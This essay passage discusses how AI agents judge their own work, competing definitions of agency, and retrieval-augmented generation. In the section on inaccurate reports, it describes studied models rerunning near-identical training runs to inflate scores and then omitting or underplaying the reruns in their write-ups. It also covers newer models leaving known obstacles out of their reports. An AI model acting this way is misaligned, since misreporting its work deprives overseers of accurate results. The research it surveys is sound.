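
The weights never change, so all the improvement comes from the notes and the repeated attempts. In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts.

Each experiment used a different evaluator. In ALFWorld, the game signalled success, and a rule detected failure when the model repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one, which an assistant doesn't have in ordinary use. The model supplied its own standard only in the programming experiment, where it wrote tests and ran its code against them.

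The programming results depended on how good the model's own tests were. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80% in one attempt and 91% with Reflexion. On MBPP, a similar set, Reflexion lowered the result from 80% to 77%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, so the system often stopped too early on MBPP. On 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full method. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but let the model keep revising, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when its code was already correct and so broke working programs.

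### Correcting oneself without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues studied the same weakness in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again, without tools or any hint about whether its first answer was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after the review, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, mostly because it changed correct answers when told to look for faults.

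Earlier studies had reported large gains from having models review their own answers. Huang and colleagues showed that in some of these studies, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the mathematics problems. The model could often improve an answer on a second try, but it couldn't tell which answers needed revising.

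Models have since learned through training to check their own work. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. Its success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its written reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other methods. Once trained, it could check its steps without the program's feedback. The result does not show how much of the gain came from checking, since the model also got better at solving problems in the first place.

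### Predicting one's own success

Noticing a mistake in a finished line of algebra is easier than predicting whether a long job will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. An agent that always said 0.77 and succeeded at 22% of its tasks would have a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 0.5.

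Predictions made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agent knew less at that point. The differences were not always statistically significant. The best-calibrated estimates came when Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. Perhaps a model rereading a plausible solution finds few faults unless someone asks it to look for them. In 2023 such instructions made models discard good answers, but here the agent was estimating how likely the work was to be right, and an agent that predicts 77% when it succeeds 22% of the time can lower its estimates a long way before they become too low.

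None of this shows whether the predictions change what agents do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by asking models for their chance of success at a task in advance, then letting them accept or decline tasks on which failure was costly. The models' decisions roughly matched what their own estimates implied, so the estimates did affect their actions. But the estimates were too high, so the models took on work they should have declined.

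The study also found that many models did not become more realistic after seeing their own successes and failures in the context. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did, and their results improved substantially as they gained experience. In a further experiment, models repaired bugs in real software projects and re-estimated their chances of success after every tool call. Several models became more overconfident as the work went on.

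Agents may also be better at recognizing a hard task than at noticing that an attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this with small open models in ALFWorld. The confidence that models stated early in an attempt separated tasks they tended to complete from tasks they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. When the paper compared several attempts at the same task, which removed differences in difficulty, the AUROC for early confidence was only 0.46 to 0.61, close to guessing.

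Over whole attempts at the same task, confidence reached about 0.65. A predictor based only on the number of steps the agent had taken reached 0.68 to 0.75, presumably because long attempts in this game usually end in failure. A wrapper that counted steps would thus have judged progress better than these models did. In a smaller trial with 64 tasks, where the software always picked the most probable token, a model with 7 billion parameters gave its chance of success as exactly 0.50 before every task. The same untrained model completed 20.1% of its tasks in the main experiment. At that rate, always answering 0.20 would have given a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 that always answering 0.50 gives regardless of the outcome. Today's leading models are far larger, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would do.

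Newer models still seem to misjudge when to stop, either continuing when they are no longer making progress or treating unfinished work as finished. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models complained of both unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed late improvements to the models, and the complaints don't show how common either error is.

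### Wrong judgements and inaccurate reports

A system can judge its work correctly and still describe it wrongly to the user. The research group Epoch AI found clear cases of this when it tested whether AI could invent a new training technique. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training.

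When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and picked out good scores. This makes a method that is no better than the old one look like an improvement. If its scores vary by chance around the old method's average, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above that average.

According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Claude's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, while GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The models therefore judged the reruns correctly but did not report them properly. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

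A newer model in the same study, Claude Fable 5.1, may have made the opposite mistake. It had probably seen the published paper in training. It started to build the technique but gave up after several experiments with bad results, although the technique works. If it concluded from those experiments that the technique didn't work, it was wrong, and reporting that conclusion accurately would also have misled the reader.

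OpenAI's latest models have a related problem with reporting. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex make such omissions much less common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to leave out "known obstacles". Better reporting would help only if the model had detected the obstacle, in which case its assessment was right but its report was incomplete.

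To tell the two failures apart, a tester needs the actual result, the report, and some evidence of what the system had concluded while it worked. The transcript often provides this evidence, but a model does not write down everything that affects its output. Its actions can also be evidence. If a model searches for a missing file four times and then writes a summary that doesn't mention the file, it presumably detected that the file was missing.

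In a system with persistent state, a false report can cause a wrong judgement later. Suppose the literature assistant cannot open a scan, skips that row, and writes "dose table checked" in its notes, which misinforms the doctor. Next week's session starts with an empty context and reads the note. It has no record of the unopened scan, so it removes the task from the backlog with that row still unchecked.

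### Thermostats, boilers and monkeys

A thermostat never estimates whether it can heat the room, even if it judges progress in a loose sense. If the burner fails, it keeps calling for heat. Many gas boilers lock themselves out and display a fault code after several failed attempts to light the burner. Such a boiler meets the definition of self-assessment in a small way, because it uses a record of its own failures to stop and signal that it needs attention, but hardly anyone would call it an agent for that reason.

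Living things can also regulate what they do without judging their competence. A bacterium swimming towards sugar compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising, without estimating how well it swims. If a spider building a web counts as an agent, as most people would say, despite having equally little insight into its own abilities, then agency does not require judging one's own ability.

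Some animals seem to judge their chances of success. Robert Hampton tested two rhesus monkeys in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, was tested on picking it out from four. On most trials, it could first choose to take the test, which earned a peanut for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline it and get a less tasty pellet. On the rest, it had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the forced ones, as one would expect if they declined when they had forgotten the picture. They chose before seeing the four pictures, so they could not have been reacting to a difficult set of options.

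The same design would work for software and does not rely on a system's self-reports. The tester lets the literature assistant pass some tables to the doctor, makes it complete others, and compares the error rates. If the error rate is just as high on the tables it chose to keep as on those it was made to complete, its choices contain no useful information about its ability.

Self-assessment matters most when nobody has matched the system to its tasks in advance. An engineer chose the thermostat for the heater, and evolution adapted the spider to building webs. But the assistant's backlog contains tasks it found for itself, and some may be beyond its abilities. If it can't tell which, the doctor has to check every table herself.

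## Which definitions of an agent require these properties

Few published definitions of an agent require it to judge its own work, and few, if any, require a task backlog. They differ most on whether an agent needs memory. Engineers tend to call any model that runs tools in a loop an agent, while some researchers and official bodies require an agent to keep information from one interaction to the next.

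### Ten definitions from 1994 to 2026

Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition, under which anything that senses and acts can be an agent, requires none of the four properties. Franklin and Graesser found this definition too broad, and they also quote Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a more demanding description from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which AI systems persist for a long time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals.

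Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, who developed the children's programming tool KidSim at Apple, defined an agent in 1994 as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". They meant persistence to exclude subroutines, which run when another part of a program calls them and then return control. A dedicated purpose is close to a standing goal. The definition requires only the program to persist, so software that ran for years without storing any information could still qualify.

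In a survey with the same title as Russell and Norvig's chapter, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

- autonomy: it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents or with people;
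- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes around it;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The stronger notion adds concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Intentions in Bratman's sense are fairly stable, so the stronger notion comes closer to requiring a standing goal, but Wooldridge and Jennings do not specify how long an intention must last.

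Engineers who work with language models use simpler definitions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) defines agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, unlike workflows, which follow paths that programmers wrote in advance. Such an agent starts from a command or a conversation and often stops when the task is complete. Anthropic also advises that an agent check its progress against real results at each step, but the definition doesn't require this.

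The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter and had a large language model (LLM) sort them into 13 groups. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Some people insist that agents need memory. Willison replies that the loop already provides short-term memory, because the conversation contains the earlier steps, and that developers can add long-term memory as extra tools.

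Official bodies often separate "AI agents" from "agentic AI". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* (March 2026), which summarizes an expert group's work, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed for specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. In this account, agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods.

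The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reports that the Supervisor's description includes overarching goals, persistent memory and self-correction. This is closer to the four marks than any other definition in the table below. Osmond and Jego object that one model with tools is enough for agentic AI, so the definition should not require coordination.

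Two recent papers, one by Foster and the other Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), give more detailed definitions, and both require memory. In the table, "within a run" means that the information or aim only has to last until the run ends.

| Definition | Persistent state | Standing goal | Backlog | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidSim | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
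| Russell and Norvig (sensing and acting) | No | No | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | Within a run | Within a run | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Anthropic | Within a run | Within a run | No | Advised |
| Willison | Within a run | Within a run | No | No |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | Within a run | No | No |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI" | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
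| Bent | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Foster | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Bent's requirements and scales

Bent wants a stricter definition because researchers use "agent" for very different things. Two papers at one AI conference had "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were programs that learned tasks such as hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning.

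Bent sets three minimum requirements:

1. **Environmental impact.** The system's actions change its environment in meaningful and lasting ways that others can observe or measure.
2. **Goal-directed behaviour.** It pursues objectives through several planned steps and adapts them to circumstances. The objectives may come from outside.
3. **State awareness.** It keeps and updates a representation of its environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

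A simple chatbot doesn't meet the definition because it only turns inputs into outputs. The literature assistant at stage 4 does, since it edits a review, plans its work to keep that review current, and reads its notes each week. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case whose status depends on how developers have connected them.

A system that passes is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. The levels can differ widely between dimensions, as they do in Bent's ratings of an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.

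| Dimension | Threshold level | Advanced level | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Chooses from preset actions | Combines tools in new ways in unstructured surroundings | Threshold |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Adapts its approach to one goal in a narrow field | Forms abstract goals and revises them | Threshold |
| Temporal coherence | Remembers the recent past | Connects memories from different periods | Intermediate |
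| Learning and adaptation | Learns in separate training rounds | Learns continuously and applies lessons elsewhere | Lowest rating, as it does not improve with experience |
| Autonomy | Has preset responses to known errors | Devises responses to new errors | Intermediate |

The vacuum cleaner does relatively well on temporal coherence because it stores a map, its cleaning history and the position of its charger. A personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences and books their travel reaches the intermediate level on everything except learning, where Bent puts it at the threshold.

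### Foster's four components

Foster defines an agent as a computational entity with four components, written (G, Π, M, E):

- G is a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs.
- M is memory, meaning accumulated state that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- E is an environment interface, made up of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

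For the stage 4 assistant, G is the instruction to keep the review current, M is its notes, and E includes its search and email tools. The model and the wrapper's loop together make up Π. Foster intends these components as a way to analyze systems, not as a mathematical theory, so the definition does not specify how to represent a history or when a goal counts as satisfied. A language model without stored state is not an agent under this definition, because it has no M and pursues no goal across interactions.

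The most important component is Π, the policy generator. A policy maps observations to actions, and most software executes a policy that somebody wrote beforehand. An automated trading system, for example, follows strategies that analysts chose. A policy generator takes a goal in ordinary language and produces a new course of action. No programmer wrote the assistant's plan to ask a Norwegian researcher for a missing trial and recheck old tables while it waits.

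Planning programs have arguably done this for decades. In 1999 NASA's Remote Agent software made plans for a spacecraft in flight and revised them when conditions changed. Foster says such planners differ from agents built on language models because engineers had first given the planners a formal model of the possible states and of what each action does. The hard part was searching within that model. A language-model agent often has to find out as it works what a tool does, which observations matter and whether it can undo an action.

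### A Kubernetes operator with all four marks

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a group of computers, called a cluster. An operator is an addition to it that looks after one application, such as a database. It works roughly like this:

1. An engineer stores a target, for example that three copies of the database should be running.
2. The operator watches the cluster and adds anything that has changed to a work queue.
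3. It takes an item from the queue and compares the actual state with the target.
4. If only two copies are running, it starts a third.
5. It records the result. If the attempt failed, it puts the item back in the queue and waits longer before trying again.

The target stays in force for months, which makes it a standing goal. The operator has persistent state because its stored target and status records survive a restart and affect what it does next. Its self-assessment is limited, like that of a gas boiler that counts its failed attempts to light.

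The queue is the weakest match. It is usually in working memory, so a restart erases it, although the operator then rebuilds it by checking everything again. If an engineer saved the queue to disk and gave urgent items priority, the operator would have a backlog in the strict sense. The operator would then meet all four definitions, but it would still be fairly ordinary infrastructure.

The operator is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, as is a thermostat. Foster excludes the operator because developers fixed its policy before it ran. If Foster is right, having all four properties is not enough to make something an agent.

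Suppose a new version of the database crashes whenever it starts because a setting is missing. An ordinary operator waits after each crash and starts it again. A tool loop with the same target could read the error log, find out which setting is missing and add it, even if nobody had foreseen the problem. Developers could give the operator a rule for this case, such as returning to the old version after five crashes, but the next unforeseen problem would need another rule.

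Foster's distinction is a matter of degree, and Foster arranges systems on a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators. The word "agent" applies at the far end, where the system determines most of its behaviour while it runs. A good objection is that a language model with fixed weights is also a fixed function, and so is the wrapper around it, so one could say that developers fixed the whole system's policy before it ran too. Foster concedes this about the model, but nobody had to list the relevant behaviours or describe in advance how each tool affects the world.

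An operator that usually follows its rules and calls a language model only when they have failed ten times would be hard to classify, but the ordinary operator is still a convincing counterexample. The four marks specify what a system stores and whether it manages its own tasks, but a system can satisfy them while handling only problems that a programmer anticipated. Intervention tests support the same conclusion, because the operator would keep starting new copies even if doing so began to crash the old ones.

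### A worker that forgets at the end of the day

Suppose a company asks a model running in a tool loop to find out why its software charges some customers twice. The model reads the code, reproduces the error, tries two repairs, runs the tests and writes an explanation. At the end of the day, the wrapper discards the context, including the to-do list. The system therefore has no persistent state, standing goal or lasting task backlog. It has only one of the four properties, self-assessment, because it used the test results to choose between the repairs.

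Anthropic's, Willison's and the OECD's definitions of an agent clearly include the worker. Under Bent's and Foster's definitions, the answer depends on what counts as an interaction. If each tool call is one, the worker qualifies, because its context carried information through hundreds of them. Miehling and colleagues similarly describe a language model as stateful because it maintains its context during a session. But if an interaction is a whole conversation, the worker does not qualify. Foster probably means a whole conversation, since the paper contrasts agents with batch jobs, which run once and end, and gives a system that keeps context across conversations as an example of an agent.

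*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) reports that the physicist Hans Briegel also requires an agent to have a memory of past experience, which it uses to simulate possible responses before it acts. A model's context from a single day might be enough to meet this requirement.

The stricter reading leads to an odd result. Suppose two copies of the worker do identical work on Monday and each saves a file of notes. On Tuesday the company restarts one copy, which reads its notes, and never runs the other again. Stored information counts as persistent state only if it affects later behaviour, so only the restarted copy had any. If agency required persistent state, the company's decision on Tuesday would determine which copy had been an agent on Monday.

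A defender of the requirement could weaken it to require only the ability to use notes later. Suppose an engineer removes the second copy's notes tool at one minute to five, after the copy has finished the repair. The copy loses that ability, but everything it did that day stays the same. It would be strange if this changed whether an agent had repaired the software. The case of amnesia supports the same conclusion for people.

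Similar reasoning applies to the other marks. The worker pursued an aim all day without a standing goal, and it chose its next steps without a lasting backlog. If it had skipped the tests, its work would probably have been worse, but it would still have been an agent. So none of the four marks is necessary. A job with many steps does need temporary state and a temporary goal, because a model that lost its aim and its earlier results after every call would keep starting over.

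The definitions disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Willison wants engineers to understand one another when they discuss a product. Foster wants computer scientists to develop better ways of managing long-running software, including how to shut it down without losing what it has accumulated. That problem hardly arises for a system whose context disappears every evening, so it makes sense for Foster to exclude such systems, even if they act just as much as those that keep their context.

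### Dennett's intentional stance

All these definitions assume that a system either has a goal or does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical makeup and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designers intended, as when people rely on an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, one attributes beliefs and desires to it and expects it to act rationally on them. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behavior one can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance.

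The word "usefully" matters because one can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it isn't useful because we already have a simpler mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

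By this standard the Kubernetes operator does poorly, because "it wants three copies and believes there are two" is no shorter than "it starts a copy when there are fewer than three". The literature assistant does much better. Describing it as wanting the trial and believing that a researcher has a copy is enough to predict that it will write to her, whereas a mechanical prediction would require a calculation with billions of weights.

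The drawback is that simplicity seems to depend on who is looking. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it by beliefs and desires. Someone who has never seen the operator's code might find such an explanation helpful, while a being with unlimited computing power might not need one even for people. Dennett considered this objection by imagining Martians who could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. He argued that they would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways.

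List also treats agency as a real property of a system, not only an observer's interpretation. On List's account, an intentional agent acts towards goals based on beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a target or rank possible outcomes. The success of the intentional stance is good evidence that a system has these states, but it doesn't make the system an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

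Critics reply that language models have no stable beliefs, since they may give different answers to different users, and that their training only rewards statistically likely text. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs about the world could be useful for predicting text, so whether a model has any is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found experimentally that language models have internal representations of places and dates that are robust to changes in the prompt.

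List's definitions of belief and desire are quite easy to meet. The operator's status record represents how things are, and its stored target represents how they should be. But the operator seems to fail a further condition for agency, that beliefs and desires explain its behaviour better than its code does. List's account doesn't require a backlog or any memory beyond the beliefs and desires themselves.

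*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also treats agency as a fact about the system, and proposes that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. A chess program that compares moves before choosing one has this ability in a narrow field, but an operator that applies its rules without comparing alternatives lacks it.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

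In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one cannot say whether a system is an agent without making several choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions, drawn mainly from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions in light of them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice.

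Applying a definition of an agent starts with deciding what counts as part of the agent. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the agent in a learning program could be taken to include the random number generator and the whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. For the literature assistant, the choice is whether to include the notes and the timer, which affects what abilities the assistant has.

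For the second condition, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The energy that topples the wall comes from outside it. More generally, they use Kenton and colleagues' causal method to find the source of an action. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the investigator puts in the causal diagram. If a diagram of the assistant includes only the timer and the weekly run, the timer appears to cause everything. Adding the backlog shows another cause of what happens in each run.

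Goals are even harder to pin down, because any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Ruling out such empty goals requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as part of the frame.

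Whether a system meets the fourth condition, adaptation, depends on which changes count. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input may look adaptive because its output changes with the input, or fixed because the rule never changes. The same question applies to the assistant's notes, because a new note can be treated as a change of policy or as a new input to the existing policy.

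Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because all four of its conditions do. Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame for later work. The argument is most convincing in borderline cases. Its premises show that two frames can classify many systems differently, but not that both frames are equally sensible. People who disagree about the assistant's timer may still agree that a bird is an agent and a falling rock is not. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than their examples support.

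Kagan and colleagues reply that this view makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. They prefer to examine the internal mechanism because behaviour can mislead. For example, the best poker player may lose through bad luck. But the border between their own classes also depends on how the system is described, so examining the mechanism still requires a frame.

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and about 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are facts, not matters of opinion. The comparison with agency is imperfect, because physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other and nobody has such a rule for agency.

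*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises another problem, an infinite regress. If an outside agent has to draw a system's boundary, that agent needs a boundary too, and so on. This is a serious objection to the view that drawing the boundary creates the agent. It need not apply to a frame of reference, since a train can move at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground whether or not anyone measures it.

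Many disputes about the literature assistant become easier to resolve once people state whether they mean the model or the whole product. Other questions can be answered without deciding whether the assistant is an agent. The reset test, for example, gives the same result either way.

### A threshold or a scale

The four conditions from 2009 set a threshold, since a system that fails any of them is not an agent. Osmond and Jego favour a different threshold. In their view, autonomy begins when developers move a model from a single pass to a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. They examined eleven legal and policy frameworks and criticize those that describe autonomy in levels instead, including the EU's AI Act.

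They illustrate this with two systems. A very advanced model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one in a loop, with permission to change a database, is "highly agentic". The first half of the comparison supports a threshold, but the word "highly" implies a scale. The step from a single pass to a loop is real, but systems that run in a loop still differ enormously. A loop can stop after one tool call or a thousand, and it can have permission to read one file or to run a company's accounts.

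Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reject a single scale as well as a sharp line. They describe each system by its profile on seven capacities:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its options;
2. having goals and directing resources towards them;
3. estimating the value of possible actions;
4. choosing and starting an action;
5. planning over time and monitoring itself;
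6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less independently.

A sponge larva ranks low on Chai and Railton's list of capacities. It swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. They place a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room similarly low, and see little reason to deny that both are agents. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current pushes it. In their view, the capacities belong together because they jointly allow a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. Of the accounts covered here, only theirs and the European Data Protection Supervisor's clearly include self-monitoring.

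A profile is better than a single scale for comparing the vacuum cleaner with the one-day software worker. The vacuum cleaner keeps its map for years and starts by itself, but it can only clean floors. The worker solves a much harder problem but keeps no memory of it afterwards. A single scale would have to rank one above the other, and it is unclear how to weigh memory against skill.

Bent combines a threshold for counting as an agent with a profile of graded dimensions. This seems the most practical arrangement, but the threshold gives awkward results. The vacuum cleaner qualifies partly because it stores a map, while the worker may not qualify because it keeps nothing between sessions. Bent already grades memory over time, so dropping the requirement that state persist between interactions would lose little. The worker would then count as an agent with a low rating for memory over time.

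Laws need to draw a line somewhere, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. Osmond and Jego warn against drawing it at the highest levels of autonomy. The rules would then exclude systems that plan and take many steps without persistent memory, even though these systems already have the tools and the loop. The one-day worker is such a system, and with the wrong permissions it could delete a customer database.

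## Why retrieval-augmented search systems are called agents

Many products sold as agents only search a collection of documents and answer questions about it. They have read-only access, so they could not delete a customer database, for example. Developers call the more flexible ones "agentic RAG", even if they wait for a question, answer it and keep nothing afterwards.

### Plain RAG step by step

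Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide the process into seven stages, which reduce to five steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages called chunks. The textbook suggests 300 to 500 tokens each, with some overlap so that context isn't lost at the boundaries.
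2. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the software stores them in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the chunks by how well they match it.
4. The software copies the best few chunks into the context, next to the question.
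5. The language model answers in a single call.

The software splits and embeds the documents before anyone asks anything. To compare a question vector q with a chunk vector d, it usually calculates their cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the doctor's question about vitamin D and falls has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a chunk about falls in care homes with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A chunk about vitamin D in oily fish with the vector (1, 0) scores only 0.6. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend adding a keyword search, which is better at finding exact strings such as a trial's registration number.

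Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write plain RAG as

y = LM([D_x, x])

where x is the question, D_x is the set of documents that a search for x returns, and y is the answer. The search depends only on the question, so nothing the model writes can lead to another search.

This is a problem when a question needs a chain of facts. Suppose the doctor asks where the lead author of the largest high-dose trial went to university. The page with the answer may never mention vitamin D, so a search for her question is unlikely to find it. The assistant has to find the author's name first. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, examined 100 wrong answers from a plain RAG system on MuSiQue, a set of such questions. In 36 cases the answer was in the collection but the single search missed it. In another 35 the system retrieved the answer but the model failed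 to understand or extract it. More searching would probably not fix those.

### Searching when the model is unsure

A system can also search while it is writing. FLARE, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, does this one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without looking anything up.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the software keeps the sentence.
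3. Otherwise the software turns the draft into a search query, adds the results to the context and has the model write the sentence again.
4. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

The system never searches when θ is 0, and searches for every sentence when θ is 1. A draft may contain the error that the search should correct. In one example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he went to the University of Delaware. FLARE can remove the low-probability words before it searches, or have a model turn them into a question about which university he attended.

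FLARE assesses its own output in the sense used here, because a confidence score decides whether it searches. The score is crude because a low probability may only mean that another wording would fit equally well, as in the "Oslo" example, and FLARE might then search needlessly. It also doesn't search when the model is confident but wrong. Jiang and colleagues defend the method by arguing that low probability often indicates missing knowledge in large models. On their four tasks, FLARE did about as well as, or better than, systems that searched once or at fixed points. But the model never chooses to search. The software applies a threshold that a programmer set to probabilities that the model computes anyway.

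### A model trained to criticize its sources

Self-RAG moves that decision into the model. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to produce special markers along with its ordinary text. The markers record four judgements:

- whether a search would help;
- whether a passage is relevant to the question;
- whether the passage fully, partly or not at all supports what the model has written;
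- how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5.

When the model's output calls for a search, the software fetches several passages. The model writes a possible next sentence for each passage and grades each sentence, and the software keeps the sentences with the best scores. A score combines the sentence's probability with a weighted sum of its grades. Suppose sentence A gets 0.95 for relevance and 0.5 for support, while sentence B gets 0.7 for both. With equal weights, the grades add up to 1.45 for A and 1.40 for B. If an operator who cares most about accuracy doubles the weight of support, the totals become 1.95 for A and 2.10 for B.

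To teach the model these judgements, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each. They trained a smaller critic model on the labels, and it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of judgement. The critic then added markers to a large set of training texts. The final model learned from those texts to produce the markers itself, so the finished system needs no separate critic.

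Self-RAG still follows a fixed procedure of searching, writing and grading. Corrective RAG, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, is more rigid. An evaluator grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the system searches the web instead. It can therefore recover from a bad search, but only in the one way its designers provided.

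### Who controls the search

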